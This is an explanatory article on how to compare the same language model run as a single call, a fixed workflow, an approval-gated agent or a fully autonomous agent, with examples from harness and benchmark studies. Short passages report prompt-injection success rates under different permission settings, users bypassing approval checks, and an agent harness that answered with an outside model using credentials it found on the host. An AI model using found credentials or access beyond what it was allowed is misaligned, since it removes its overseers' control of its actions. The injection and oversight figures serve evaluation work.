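# Comparing agentic and bounded configurations of the same AI model

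## What is being compared when one model is run as an agent and as a bounded system?

A large language model is a set of trained numerical weights that turns one piece of text into another. It needs other software to open files, run programs or send emails, and the people who write that software decide how much to leave to the model. They can call the model once and take its answer, make it one step in a script, let it propose actions for a person to approve, or let it act without approval until it signals that the task is done. Researchers can therefore keep the weights the same and change only this arrangement to see how autonomy affects results, expense and accidents.

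Each arrangement is called a configuration, or an arm, which in clinical trials means a group of patients on the same treatment. All arms of a comparison share the same underlying model.

### One bug report, four arms

Suppose a user of a calendar program reports that it crashes whenever she enters 29 February. The program's code is in a repository, a shared store that holds several thousand files, their history and a set of automated tests. Someone has to find the fault and write a patch, a short list of lines to change.

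The simplest arm is a single call. The model receives the report and a few preselected files, and it returns a patch. It cannot open any other file, even if the fault is there. It also gets no feedback on whether its patch works.

In a fixed workflow, people set the order of the steps in advance. A script might ask the model to name the files most likely to be relevant, paste those files into a second request, ask for ten candidate patches, run the tests on each patch and keep the one that passes the most. This can take dozens of model calls and tool uses without the model ever choosing the next step. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which grades chemistry systems by autonomy, explicitly excludes the number of tool calls as a criterion and places workflows with a fixed sequence at the lowest level, however many tools they use.

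Under approval-gated execution, the model chooses each step, but a person must approve it before it runs. The model might propose searching the code for the word "February". If the person accepts, the command runs, and the model sees the output and proposes the next one. If she refuses, the model has to try something else. Under full autonomy, the model needs no approval. It searches, edits, runs the tests, reads the error message, edits again, and stops when it declares the bug fixed. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, notes that even here developers commonly add a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds, which stops the model if it hasn't already finished. The other three arms are bounded configurations.

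The harness, which many papers call the "scaffold", is the software around the model. It builds the model's input, carries out the model's requests and ends the run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent's harness as the software that provides the control loop, tool execution and turn management. To run the tests, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The harness reads the call, runs the tests and adds their output to the model's next input. That output is environment feedback, meaning information that the world returns during the run. Control flow is the order of the steps. A script sets this order in the fixed workflow, while the model's successive choices determine it in the gated and autonomous arms.

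Anthropic distinguishes "workflows", which follow predefined code paths, from "agents", in which the model directs its own process. Some systems don't fit neatly into either category. For example, a script can send a failed test's error message back to the model and ask for a new patch, up to five times, so the model gets feedback without choosing any of the steps. Under the criteria in *Molecular LLM Agents*, this loop may already be above the lowest level, because evidence from the run changes the candidate. A separate experiment is needed to determine whether the gain comes from feedback or from letting the model choose its own steps.

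### Why anyone wants the number

Some of the demand for this comparison comes from AI safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, discusses "bounded autonomy", in which systems execute well-scoped tasks with a clearly limited set of resources, more like tools than free-ranging agents. It also suggests that an agent ask for approval before consequential actions. The paper says that safer designs can be slower, more expensive or less capable, and that developers should measure these drawbacks in a setting as close as possible to real deployment.

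Shah and colleagues only guess at how much is lost when a human issues the commands. They write that this adds overhead but "arguably doesn't leave too much value on the table", since tasks such as curing diseases need deep expertise and rarely need full autonomy. That may be right, but the calendar bug needs expertise too, and a model's expertise is of little use if it cannot open the file that contains the fault. They also expect the trade-off to change. Agents are unreliable enough that they need many check-ins anyway, but as they improve, users may prefer fewer, leaving safety aside. The loss measured on one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

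In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected statements about agents from product material, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They sorted the claimed benefits and harms by the value at stake, such as privacy, safety or efficiency, and examined how each changes as people cede control. They found that safety, security and privacy risks all grow. They conclude that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit" and that systems which keep some human control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

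"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" is weakest on benefits. It lists assistance and efficiency among the things that could improve with autonomy, but its method cannot show by how much. Its case would be much stronger if a model fixed as many bugs under a script as on its own, whereas opponents could cite a specific loss if the model fixed only half as many under the script. The paper defines a "fully autonomous" system as one that can write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints, which is a different test from whether a person approves each action.

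The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports a contrasting claim from Anthropic, which sells agents. Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. This claim also concerns what a given model would do with fewer constraints.

Developers compare the two configurations to find out whether a task needs an agent. An agent that searches and retries uses more computation and time than a single call, and its early mistakes can compound. Anthropic tells developers to start with the simplest solution and add complexity "only when it demonstrably improves outcomes", which requires comparing the two. It says a single call with retrieved documents and a few worked examples is enough for many applications.

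### What developers deploy

Most systems that companies call agents are fairly bounded, at least in the best survey so far. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 teams that had systems in production or pilot use. Sixteen used structured workflows, in which people had set the sequence of tasks beforehand. One team's system automates insurance approvals by looking up coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always in that order, with some freedom inside each step. Another team's system recommends actions on live infrastructure, and engineers execute them. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, and it did so inside a sandbox (an isolated environment) with rigorous automated checks.

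The same researchers also ran an online survey, in which developers of 60 systems answered the question on steps. Of these systems, 68% ran fewer than 10 steps before a human intervened (the abstract gives "at most 10"), and 47% ran fewer than 5. Research prototypes ran for longer. The interviewed teams said they limited how long their systems ran without human intervention for reliability and control.

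Pan and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence. They found their interviewees by snowball sampling, starting with teams in their own professional network and adding others as findings emerged. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and some companies could not take part because of their own policies. The survey was advertised at Berkeley events, in an online course and on social media. It received 306 valid responses, of which Pan and colleagues kept the 86 that described systems in production or pilot phases.

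The survey counts designs, so it does not compare agents with bounded systems either. The developers believe that they give up capability for control, but only 39% of respondents had compared their system with any non-agentic baseline, and those baselines were existing software or human work, not the same model in a simpler harness. Among those who evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred the agent, which is unsurprising because they had all already deployed one.

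*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform on which users build automations by connecting boxes on a screen. As in the previous study, the model was usually a component inside a larger automation. Planning or agentic execution was its main task in about 17% of templates. Unlike in the previous study, human approval gates were relatively uncommon. The two studies can both be right, because templates are designs that people share, and the files don't show how often they run or whether a person checks the output afterwards.

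The production data also stop in November 2025, and coding tools have changed since then. In an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic reports that coding agents are now active in over twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025.

### Why two products cannot settle it

Comparing two different products cannot isolate the effect of running a model as an agent rather than as a bounded system, because the products also differ in other ways. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agent products. One of them, ChatGPT Agent, asks for approval at sensitive steps such as checkout, while another, Perplexity's browser Comet, proceeds on its own once a user has given it a task. If Comet booked more flights in a test, the reason might be the missing approval step, the model, the prompts, the tools,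 or the way each product reads a web page. An outsider can't change one of these and keep the rest fixed, because most developers in the index build their own layers on top of another firm's model, and 23 of the 30 products are fully closed. HubSpot's agent builder even selects the model automatically.

Comparing configurations that run different models can reverse the apparent sign of an effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation of prompt injection that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in material the agent reads. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding tool Codex, they succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with an automatic review of the model's actions, a rate more than two thirds lower. Against recent Claude models in Claude Code with permission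 checks switched off, they succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. Comparing that figure with the 5.83% for GPT-5.6 Sol would wrongly suggest that reviewing actions makes an agent easier to attack.

A fair comparison of the agentic and bounded configurations must use the same model in both. It must also meet several other conditions, but no other precaution makes up for using different models.

### Autonomy by degrees

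Four arms are convenient for an experiment, but they are points picked from a more continuous range. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition of "agent" and compare several published autonomy scales. The scale closest to a same-model experiment comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, and define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Their five levels follow the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate the levels with an imagined agent that has the same model, tools and computer and receives the same research request at every level. At level 1 the user plans the work and asks for help, while at level 5 the user can only read the logs or press an emergency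 off-switch.

The table places the arms on this scale, on Mitchell and colleagues' levels based on who controls the program's flow, and on the OECD's four levels of human control, as Lassiter and Bent give them. The scales were not designed for these arms, so some placements are judgement calls.

| Arm, on the calendar bug | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Program flow (Mitchell and colleagues) | Control over actions (OECD) |
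|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | Level 1, operator | Level 1: the model has no effect on it | The human alone decides whether to act |
| Fixed workflow | Up to level 5 while the script runs | Level 1, or 2 if the model's answer selects a branch | Depends on whether a person or the script installs the patch |
| Approval of every command | Level 1, though the model does the planning | Level 4: the model controls iteration; level 5 if it writes and runs new code | The system proceeds only if the human approves |
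| Approval of risky commands only | Level 4, approver | Level 4 or 5 | Mixed |
| Full autonomy | Level 5, observer | Level 4 or 5 | The system acts without human involvement |

The fixed workflow ranks near the top of the user-role scale because nobody intervenes while the script runs, but at the bottom of a scale of how much the model decides, because it decides almost nothing. Staufer and colleagues found the same mismatch in business automation platforms, where people lay out the triggers and actions by hand but the finished product often operates at levels 3 to 5 of the user-role scale. "More autonomous" can therefore refer to at least two changes, one in who orders the steps and one in who permits the actions. Going from the fixed workflow to full autonomy changes who orders the steps, while going from approval gating to full autonomy changes who permits the actions. If an experimenter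 reports only "agent against non-agent", readers can't tell which change she made.

Approval gating varies widely, as the split into two rows suggests, and users move between its levels. Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people tire of this and stop paying close attention. Anthropic later found that users approved 97% of the prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. In August 2026, it replaced the person with an automated check by default on most individual and team plans. The same product, running the same weights, can therefore be a gated system in one session and close to fully autonomous in another.

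Feng and colleagues also sketch a way to measure an agent's level of autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without a user. If it misses a chosen success threshold, a standby user, human or simulated, begins to approve and reject actions, then to give advice, and so on down the levels until the agent passes. This procedure rightly varies the arrangement around a fixed model. However, it stops at the first level that works, so a team would learn how much help its agent needs with the calendar bug, but not how many more or fewer bugs the same model would have fixed under a script.

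## What makes two configurations a fair comparison?

Suppose the team behind the calendar program runs the same model twice on 100 old bug reports. The model fixes 60 bugs working on its own and 45 under a script. If the team ran both configurations the way it would in practice, a manager can use this result to choose between them for next month. But a researcher can't tell from it how much the model gained from choosing its own steps, because the model could also search the whole repository when working on its own, but not under the script.

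The manager wants to know which complete system does better as people would really deploy it. The researcher wants to know how much one ingredient, the freedom to choose the next step, contributes. The agent's better search isn't a problem for the manager, since she gets it along with the agent, but it ruins the researcher's comparison because it could also affect the results.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, similarly distinguish asking which model contributes more under a fixed harness from asking which agent product performs best end to end. They want everything around the model standardised only for the first question. They compare models, whereas here the model stays fixed and the harness changes. The same reasoning applies, because crediting a result to one part of a system requires keeping the other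 parts fixed.

### Five changes at once

Going from a single call to full autonomy changes at least five things. The table sets them out for the calendar bug.

| Arm | Tools | Information | Model calls | Who sets the order of steps | Who can stop an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | None | The report and the files that people selected | One | There is only one step | Nobody needs to, since the model only writes text |
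| Fixed workflow | Those the script runs | The same, plus any results the script passes on | As many as the script makes | The script's authors | The script's authors, in advance, by leaving the action out |
| Approval-gated execution | Those the model requests and the approver allows | The report, the results of approved actions, and refusals | Varies by run | The model, within what the approver allows | The approver, before the action runs |
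| Full autonomy | Any the harness offers | The report and the results of whatever the model ran | Varies by run | The model | Nobody beforehand, though a limit or an off-switch can end the run |

Approval gating and full autonomy differ mainly in the last column, although a refusal also gives the model information and may lead it to make extra calls. A single call and full autonomy differ in every column, so it is hard to attribute the gap between their scores to any one difference.

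Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, measured the effects of some of these changes separately. To study whether tools make model rankings more stable when the wording of a question changes, they ran six open models on the same questions under several conditions. One set of questions was about molecules, such as how many heavy atoms a molecule contains. Phi-4 answered 57% correctly when it reasoned without tools and 75% when it could call a program that computes the answer. It scored 51% when the researchers kept the tool loop but made every tool return "no information", and 98% when they removed the loop and printed the program's report in the prompt.

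The 18-point gain from tools therefore came from the information, and Phi-4 did best when it didn't have to decide whether to fetch it. Printing the report is in effect a small fixed workflow, in which software runs the right program every time. An experimenter who had run only the first two conditions might have attributed the gain to autonomy, though a script can produce all of it. Phi-4 is the extreme case, since the other five models scored at least 92% with the tool loop. The molecule questions also suit a script unusually well, because a single program fully answers each one and the researchers knew which program to run. By contrast, nobody knows beforehand which command will reveal the fault in the calendar program.

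### What "only the arm varies" means

A formal definition makes it easier to say which parts of a system an experimenter has changed. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, who ran five models under five agent harnesses on 107 medical tasks, define a harness as three procedures, h = (C, U, T): a context builder, a state update and a stopping rule. The state sₜ holds everything the run has accumulated by step t, including the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. As long as T(sₜ) = 0, the harness repeats three steps:

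1. cₜ = C(sₜ). The context builder selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model will read.
2. aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ). The model reads this context and responds. The sign ~ means that the response is a random draw, because the same context can produce different responses.
3. (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ; x). The update carries out the response in the environment of task x, collects the observation oₜ and produces the next state.

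The run ends when the stopping rule returns 1. A scoring rule R then turns the record of the run into a score Y between 0 and 1.

Wang and colleagues wrote this for agents, but it also fits the bounded arms. In a single call, T ends the run after one response and U stores the answer. In a fixed workflow, C inserts the script's prompt for each step, U runs the script's tools, and T ends the run at the end of the script. Under approval gating, U shows each action to a person before running it and returns any refusal as the observation. The approver is thus part of the harness, so replacing a strict approver with a lenient one creates a different arm. Under full autonomy, U runs any action the harness permits, and T ends the run when the model signals that the task is finished or a limit is reached.

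"Only the arm varies" then means that the model π, the task x, the starting state s₀ and the scoring rule R stay the same while (C, U, T) changes. The effect of the arm is the difference in expected score, E[Y | h₁] − E[Y | h₂], averaged over the tasks. This is enough for the whole-system question. The ingredient question also requires the two harnesses to be identical except for the part that implements the ingredient. That is fairly easy for an approval gate, which an experimenter can switch on and off inside U. It is harder for the freedom to choose the next step, because a script that fixes the order affects which prompt comes next, which tool runs and when the run stops, and so changes C, U and T together.

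### What to hold equal

The model version must match for either question, and reading a settings file isn't enough to confirm that it does. Wang and colleagues served each model from their own machines, with the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and context window (the most text the model can take in at once) for all five harnesses. They also traced each harness's network connections before including it. They excluded one candidate, Moltis, because it was answering with a different model on an outside machine, using credentials it had found on the host.

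When the aim is to isolate the effect of one component, both configurations should use the same reasoning setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. In a comparison of whole systems, the setting can differ. For example, a team might reasonably use the highest setting for a single call, because the model gets only one chance, and a lower setting for an agent that can correct itself. The team should then report both settings, since part of the difference in results may come from them.

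Task information is harder to equalise, because a single call often cannot hold all of it. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether models can reproduce language-modelling research, runs the same models with a single prompt and as agents. A whole code repository does not fit into the prompt, so the researchers extract the relevant code for the single-prompt arm, while the agent has to find it itself. This can help the single call by removing the need to search, or hurt it if the extract misses something. To isolate the value of choosing steps, an experimenter could give the agent the same extract at the start. In a whole-system comparison, each arm gets what it would have in practice, and the work of preparing the extract counts against the single call.

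Information can also leak into one arm by accident. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 build simple prediction programs for published scientific tasks, and compared single attempts with longer runs on nine tasks. The single attempts used redacted documentation, but in most of the longer runs the documentation gave the published score for most tasks. In two five-hour runs, the model used such scores to estimate its test performance. Ellington and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison therefore does not fully isolate the effect of extra computation.

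Differences in tool access can also make a comparison unfair. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a set of scientific research tasks for comparing agents with one another, includes a standard search tool over a fixed collection of papers. The researchers argue that without one, nobody can tell whether a winning agent is more capable or just has a better source. They still admit agents with their own tools, but label each entry's tooling as standard, custom interface or fully custom. Allowing custom tools but labelling them is a sensible rule for whole-system comparisons generally.

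A single model call cannot use tools, but the software around it can. *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026) tests an agent that rewrites constraint models, which are formal descriptions of a problem for a solver program to work on. Its strongest bounded arm makes five independent calls to the agent's underlying model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks each candidate with the agent's validation tool, and keeps the best valid one. The bounded arm therefore benefits from the tools but lacks the agent's reasoning between attempts, its iteration and its repairs.

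The grader should be identical for both questions, and it should accept an answer wherever a configuration normally puts it. Agents tend to write answers to a file, whereas a single call can only reply. Wang and colleagues accepted both, and found that 17% of the answers to their questions about long patient histories appeared only in the final reply. Grading the file alone would have lowered one model's scores (Nemotron-3.5) from 0.55–0.71 across harnesses to 0.20–0.43, and would have changed the ranking of the harnesses. Scores also depend on how the grader reads a multiple-choice answer. On questions about graphs, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored Phi-4 at 71% when they took the most probable option letter at the start of the response, and at 80% when they read the letter after an answer line.

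The same time limit may constrain only one configuration. A single call finishes well within an hour, but Wang and colleagues found that an agent running Qwen3.6 in one harness hit their one-hour limit in 50 of 96 runs on clinical calculations. When they recounted the answers at earlier cutoffs, the gap between harnesses in the share of questions answered narrowed from 49 to 29 percentage points as more time passed. A comparison meant to help someone choose a system should use the limit that users would tolerate, while one meant to isolate the effect of an ingredient should set the limit high enough that it rarely matters. Computation needs separate treatment because configurations given equal time may use different amounts of it.

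### As released, or rebuilt on one base?

Researchers disagree about whether to run each harness as its makers ship it or to rebuild every configuration on one shared base. The debate is mostly about comparing models or agent harnesses with each other, but anyone who compares agents with bounded systems faces the same choice.

Zhu and colleagues want a shared harness, which they compare to a wind tunnel, where engineers test two wings in the same airflow instead of flying them on different aircraft. They object to using products such as Claude Code for this purpose, because the vendor has tuned them to its own model, and testing another company's model in them would mainly show how well it works in a harness tuned for a different model. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a reference harness with a fixed version, to which research groups would add features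 one at a time as separate extensions. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), a test of how models explore data, keeps its agent simple, arguing that optimising the harness for high scores would confound the assessment of the models.

Other studies run the harnesses that people use. *Harness-Bench* (2026) runs seven harnesses in their native form on a common set of tasks. *When Agents Fail* (2026) connects models through each harness's own interface, keeps the original graders and varies either the model or the harness. The results apply to real products, but they don't show which part of a harness caused the difference.

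Harnesses compared "as released" are also rarely run exactly as released. Wang and colleagues took this approach but had to change some defaults so that every harness could complete the tasks. They raised one harness's output limit because it had cut off tool calls on 15 of 32 calculation tasks, and they raised another's limit on rounds of tool use from about 11 to 200. On browser tasks, they had Codex approve certain tools automatically. That makes sense in an unattended test, but the score is then little evidence of how Codex performs when a person has to approve those tools.

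The same researchers also built MH-Lab, a small harness that served as a shared base in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. Without the mechanism that summarises old history, Qwen3.6's success rate on browser tasks fell by 39 percentage points, from 44%. But they had restricted how much text the model could take in so that summarising would be needed. In the released harnesses, with normal limits, summarising happened in only 2–5% of runs. Summaries can therefore be vital on long tasks, but they explain little of the difference between the released harnesses.

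Zhu and colleagues concede that controlled environments are less realistic, but liken them to a written exam, which still allows candidates to be compared. This is a decent defence when the aim is to rank models. It is weaker when the aim is to measure the gap between a script and an agent, because controlled environments remove surprises, such as a website that has changed overnight, and these may be exactly what would break a script but not an agent.

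A study that can run both the shared base and the released harness should report both, since the first suits the ingredient question and the second suits the whole-system question. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), which compares ways of giving agents a memory, has a workable format for this. Its main comparison uses the same model, tools, memory size and number of updates for every method, and a separate "native-setting" table covers methods that need extra training or a much larger search.

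### One matched pair in full

In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) matched a single call and an agent with unusual care. Programming-contest websites judge a submitted program by running it on hidden test inputs, and they accept a faulty program if no input triggers its bug. The researchers asked models to write inputs that would expose such bugs. Most of their paper compares agents with official test suites and with other ways of generating tests, but one check compares a single call with an agent on the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agent runs in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness for coding agents.

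Both arms received the problem statement and one correct solution, and neither saw the faulty programs. The researchers gave the single-call prompt the same objective as the agent's instructions and an almost identical checklist of input types to try, such as minimal cases and extreme values. Each arm could submit up to 50 inputs, either typed out or generated by a C++ program it wrote. Without the generator option, the single call would have been artificially handicapped, since no model can usefully type out an input with 100,000 elements. The harness compiled and ran the single call's generator afterwards, without returning the result to the model. The researchers also disabled the tool that normally lets the agent draft its own faulty programs and check whether its inputs expose them, so neither arm learned which inputs worked.

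A published table compares the agentic and bounded configurations on twelve points, nine of which match. Both configurations had the same model, objective, starting information, budget, and checklist. Both had to produce legal inputs and could write a generator, and neither had the final test programs or any signal that an input had caught a bug. They differed on the other three points, since only the agent could check inputs against the correct solution while it worked, see the results of what it ran, and revise.

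The same software then scored both arms on 19 problems with 62 faulty programs in total. An input counted only if a validator confirmed that the problem statement allowed it. The score, cov@50, is the expected share of faulty programs caught by 50 inputs drawn at random from an arm's legal inputs. If an arm has fewer than 50 legal inputs, the score uses all of them.

| Configuration | cov@50 | Agent's lead (95% interval) |
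|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.903 | |
| Single call, average of four runs | 0.665 | 0.238 (0.074 to 0.417) |
| Inputs from the four single calls, mixed | 0.790 | 0.113 (−0.102 to 0.339) |
| Best of the four single calls on each problem | 0.855 | 0.048 (−0.130 to 0.212) |

The agent clearly beat the average single call, which missed about three and a half times as many faulty programs. Its lead over the mixture, which fills the 50 places with inputs from the four calls in turn, is much less certain. The mixture closes 53% of the gap between the average call and the agent, and the interval for the remaining difference includes zero. The last row is only an upper bound, because picking the best call requires the faulty programs that the inputs are meant to catch.

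Some of the single call's losses look accidental. On three of the 19 problems, one of the four calls produced no legal input, and the model had no way to find this out. An inability to build large inputs was not the cause, since maximum-size cases made up 41–55% of the single call's legal inputs and only 18% of the agent's.

Xie and colleagues attribute the agent's lead to "the wrapper as a whole", and their design can't support a more specific claim. The configurations started with the same information but differed in their tools, what the model learned during the run, the number of calls and what determined the order of the steps. A script that returned compiler and validator messages to the model might close much of the gap without letting the model choose its steps. They also call the comparison conservative toward the agent because they disabled one of its tools. Disabling the tool does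 put the agent at a disadvantage, but they equalised the number of inputs rather than the computation used to produce them, which probably favours the agent. The table of equivalences also has no row for the reasoning setting.

### Weakened baselines

Agents often come as finished products, but someone has to write the single call or script for the experiment, often the agent's own developers. If they write it carelessly, the comparison unfairly favors the agent.

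There is good evidence from outside agent research that this happens. For the 36 published deep-learning results in their main experiment, Ellington and colleagues found that the typical simple program covered 95.5% of the distance between a trivial guess and the published score, and on 12 tasks it matched or beat the published method. Claude could usually see the score to aim for in the documentation, but the original researchers could have built such baselines too. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) similarly reports that, on every engineering simulation benchmark it replicated, at least one of four general-purpose coding agents matched or beat the specialised agent's published score. This is weaker evidence because it compares agents with agents, the models differ, and picking the best of four favours the general-purpose side.

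*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), a paper on hardware design, gives the most concrete advice. It recommends comparing four configurations, each built on the one before. The first is a competent human team with version control, automated tests and the ability to reuse earlier results. The second adds a model that generates and repairs designs in the same environment. The third adds an agent that plans the work and runs the same tools. The fourth adds the paper's own proposal, a system that tracks which evidence still holds after a design changes. Wang warns experimenters not to switch off caching or sensible automated testing in the earlier configurations "merely to manufacture an advantage", and asks them to use the same model and tool interfaces where feasible. Wang also says that if a workflow involves more human review, the comparison should count that effort, which applies to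 an approval-gated configuration. The paper reports no such experiment, so the advice rests on argument.

For the calendar bug, the script should therefore have whatever a competent team would give it. If the agent's harness retries after a network failure and the script does not, part of the agent's lead comes from the retries. The constraint-modelling study shows how much a basic safeguard can matter. Its single-call version produced an invalid candidate on four of 15 problems and had no other candidate to use, whereas the five-call version could discard invalid candidates and keep a valid one.

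The agentic arm can also be the weak one. On questions about financial tables, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 55% correctly by reasoning alone, 22% with their tool loop and 19% when the tools returned nothing. Most of the drop therefore came from the loop. A better loop, or a model more used to that format, might have avoided it, so it would be wrong to attribute the 33-point drop to autonomy. Both arms need to be built with comparable care, including comparable effort on their prompts.

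## How much does the configuration matter when the model stays the same?

If the calendar team's agent fixes 60 bugs and its script fixes 45, the team can't attribute the gap to autonomy without knowing how much the agent's score would change under another agent harness. Two harnesses can both let the model choose its steps but differ in their tools, prompts and handling of old text. If switching harnesses changes the score by 15 bugs, differences like these could explain the whole gap between the agent and the script.

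Most published same-model experiments compare agents that use different harnesses. Their results show how much a harness can matter, but not what a bounded configuration gains or loses.

### A gap of 28 points, and what it contains

The largest gap in a planned experiment comes from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

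One harness uses ReAct, the standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plans, acts, and reviews the answer, which it can send back for more work. In planner-then-executor, the model first writes a plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The two planning harnesses impose some order, but the model still picks its own tool calls in all three, so none is a fixed workflow.

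On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% under ReAct and 84% under Planner-Actor-Rater. That 28-point gap is the headline result, but the harnesses had different tools. ReAct kept the benchmark's default set, which includes a web browser that the model operates page by page. The two planning harnesses had a search tool and a text editor instead. Starace had planned to give all three harnesses the same tools and acknowledges that only the comparison between the two planning harnesses is not confounded by different tools.

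The table shows both gaps for the harder questions, calculated from Starace's published counts. It leaves out runs that a software defect ended.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap across all three | Gap with equal tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 points | 3 points |
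| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 points | 1 point |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points | 11 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points | 4 points |

With equal tools, the gap for Opus almost disappears. Planning may still have helped Opus, since ReAct had no planning step, but the search tool could just as well explain the whole 28-point gap. The search tool also varied between models, because the harness used each provider's own search service when possible. That might be why the Claude models gained so much more than GPT-5.5 when switched from ReAct.

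The tools also affect one of Starace's main conclusions. Starace pre-registered the prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Across the three Claude models, from weakest to strongest, the gaps on easier questions were 25, 13 and 3 points, as predicted. On harder questions they were 26, 22 and 28, so Starace rejected the prediction. With equal tools, the gaps were 26, 3 and 1, which fits the prediction rather well, although Gemini's 11-point gap shows that a strong model can still be sensitive to its harness.

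The headline figure also depends on how the defective runs are counted. Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library did not recognise, which affected 314 runs, all of them with Claude models in the planning harnesses. Counting these runs as wrong answers gives Opus a gap of 14 points on the harder questions, while excluding them gives 28. The first method counts a service fault against the planning harnesses. The second is accurate only if the lost runs would have succeeded as often as the others, which is doubtful, because the error arose when the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the context, and that tends to happen in long runs. On the easier questions, excluding the runs reduced Opus's gap from 13 points to 3.

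The configuration also changed how the models worked, and taking more actions did not necessarily mean getting more done. On the harder questions, the models made an average of 22 tool calls under ReAct, 9 under Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 under planner-then-executor. After a tool error, they still reached a correct answer in 38% of runs under ReAct, compared with 57% under Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% under planner-then-executor.

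### Coding agents

The gaps are smaller when researchers compare finished coding products. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, for 300 runs in all. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. With only 50 tasks, the 95% interval for MiniMax's 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so the true gap could be much larger.

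The harnesses failed in different ways, and these differences were similar for both models. Goose tended to stop without a solution. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or reached its 40-turn limit. OpenCode had no turn limit and more often ran out of time. Two harnesses with equal scores can therefore leave a user with different work to do afterwards.

The most striking result is the difference in token use. With Qwen, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write) for each task it solved, roughly 40 times as many as Goose, which used about 28,000. The ratio was also roughly 40 with MiniMax. The number of turns explains little of the difference, since OpenCode averaged 22 turns with Qwen and Goose averaged 18.

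Part of this ratio may come from a difference in how tokens are counted. OpenCode's totals include cached tokens, which are text the provider has already processed and stored, whereas Goose reports a single total with no breakdown. Goose's total averages about 750 tokens per turn across all its runs with Qwen, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A harness that resends the instructions and the history at each turn would be unlikely to stay within 750. Vats and Golev list the difference in counting as a limitation but consider the ratio robust because it rests on totals, an argument that works only if both totals count the same things.

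*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a harness can matter very little. Dan, Da and colleagues repaired a popular benchmark of software tasks and ran three models with downloadable weights on all 642 tasks in three harnesses: mini-swe-agent, which has only a command line, and Pi and OpenCode, which add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Range on the 51 hardest tasks |
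|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 43 to 44 solved |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 41 to 45 solved |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 21 to 32 solved |

The harness accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. Almost all the rest was variation between runs. The harness and model shares are small partly because most runs succeeded. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were already within four points of 100%. The hardest tasks leave more room for improvement. Inkling solved 32 of them with its best harness and 21 with its worst, a gap of about 22 percentage points. GLM-5.3's results barely changed between harnesses, even on these tasks.

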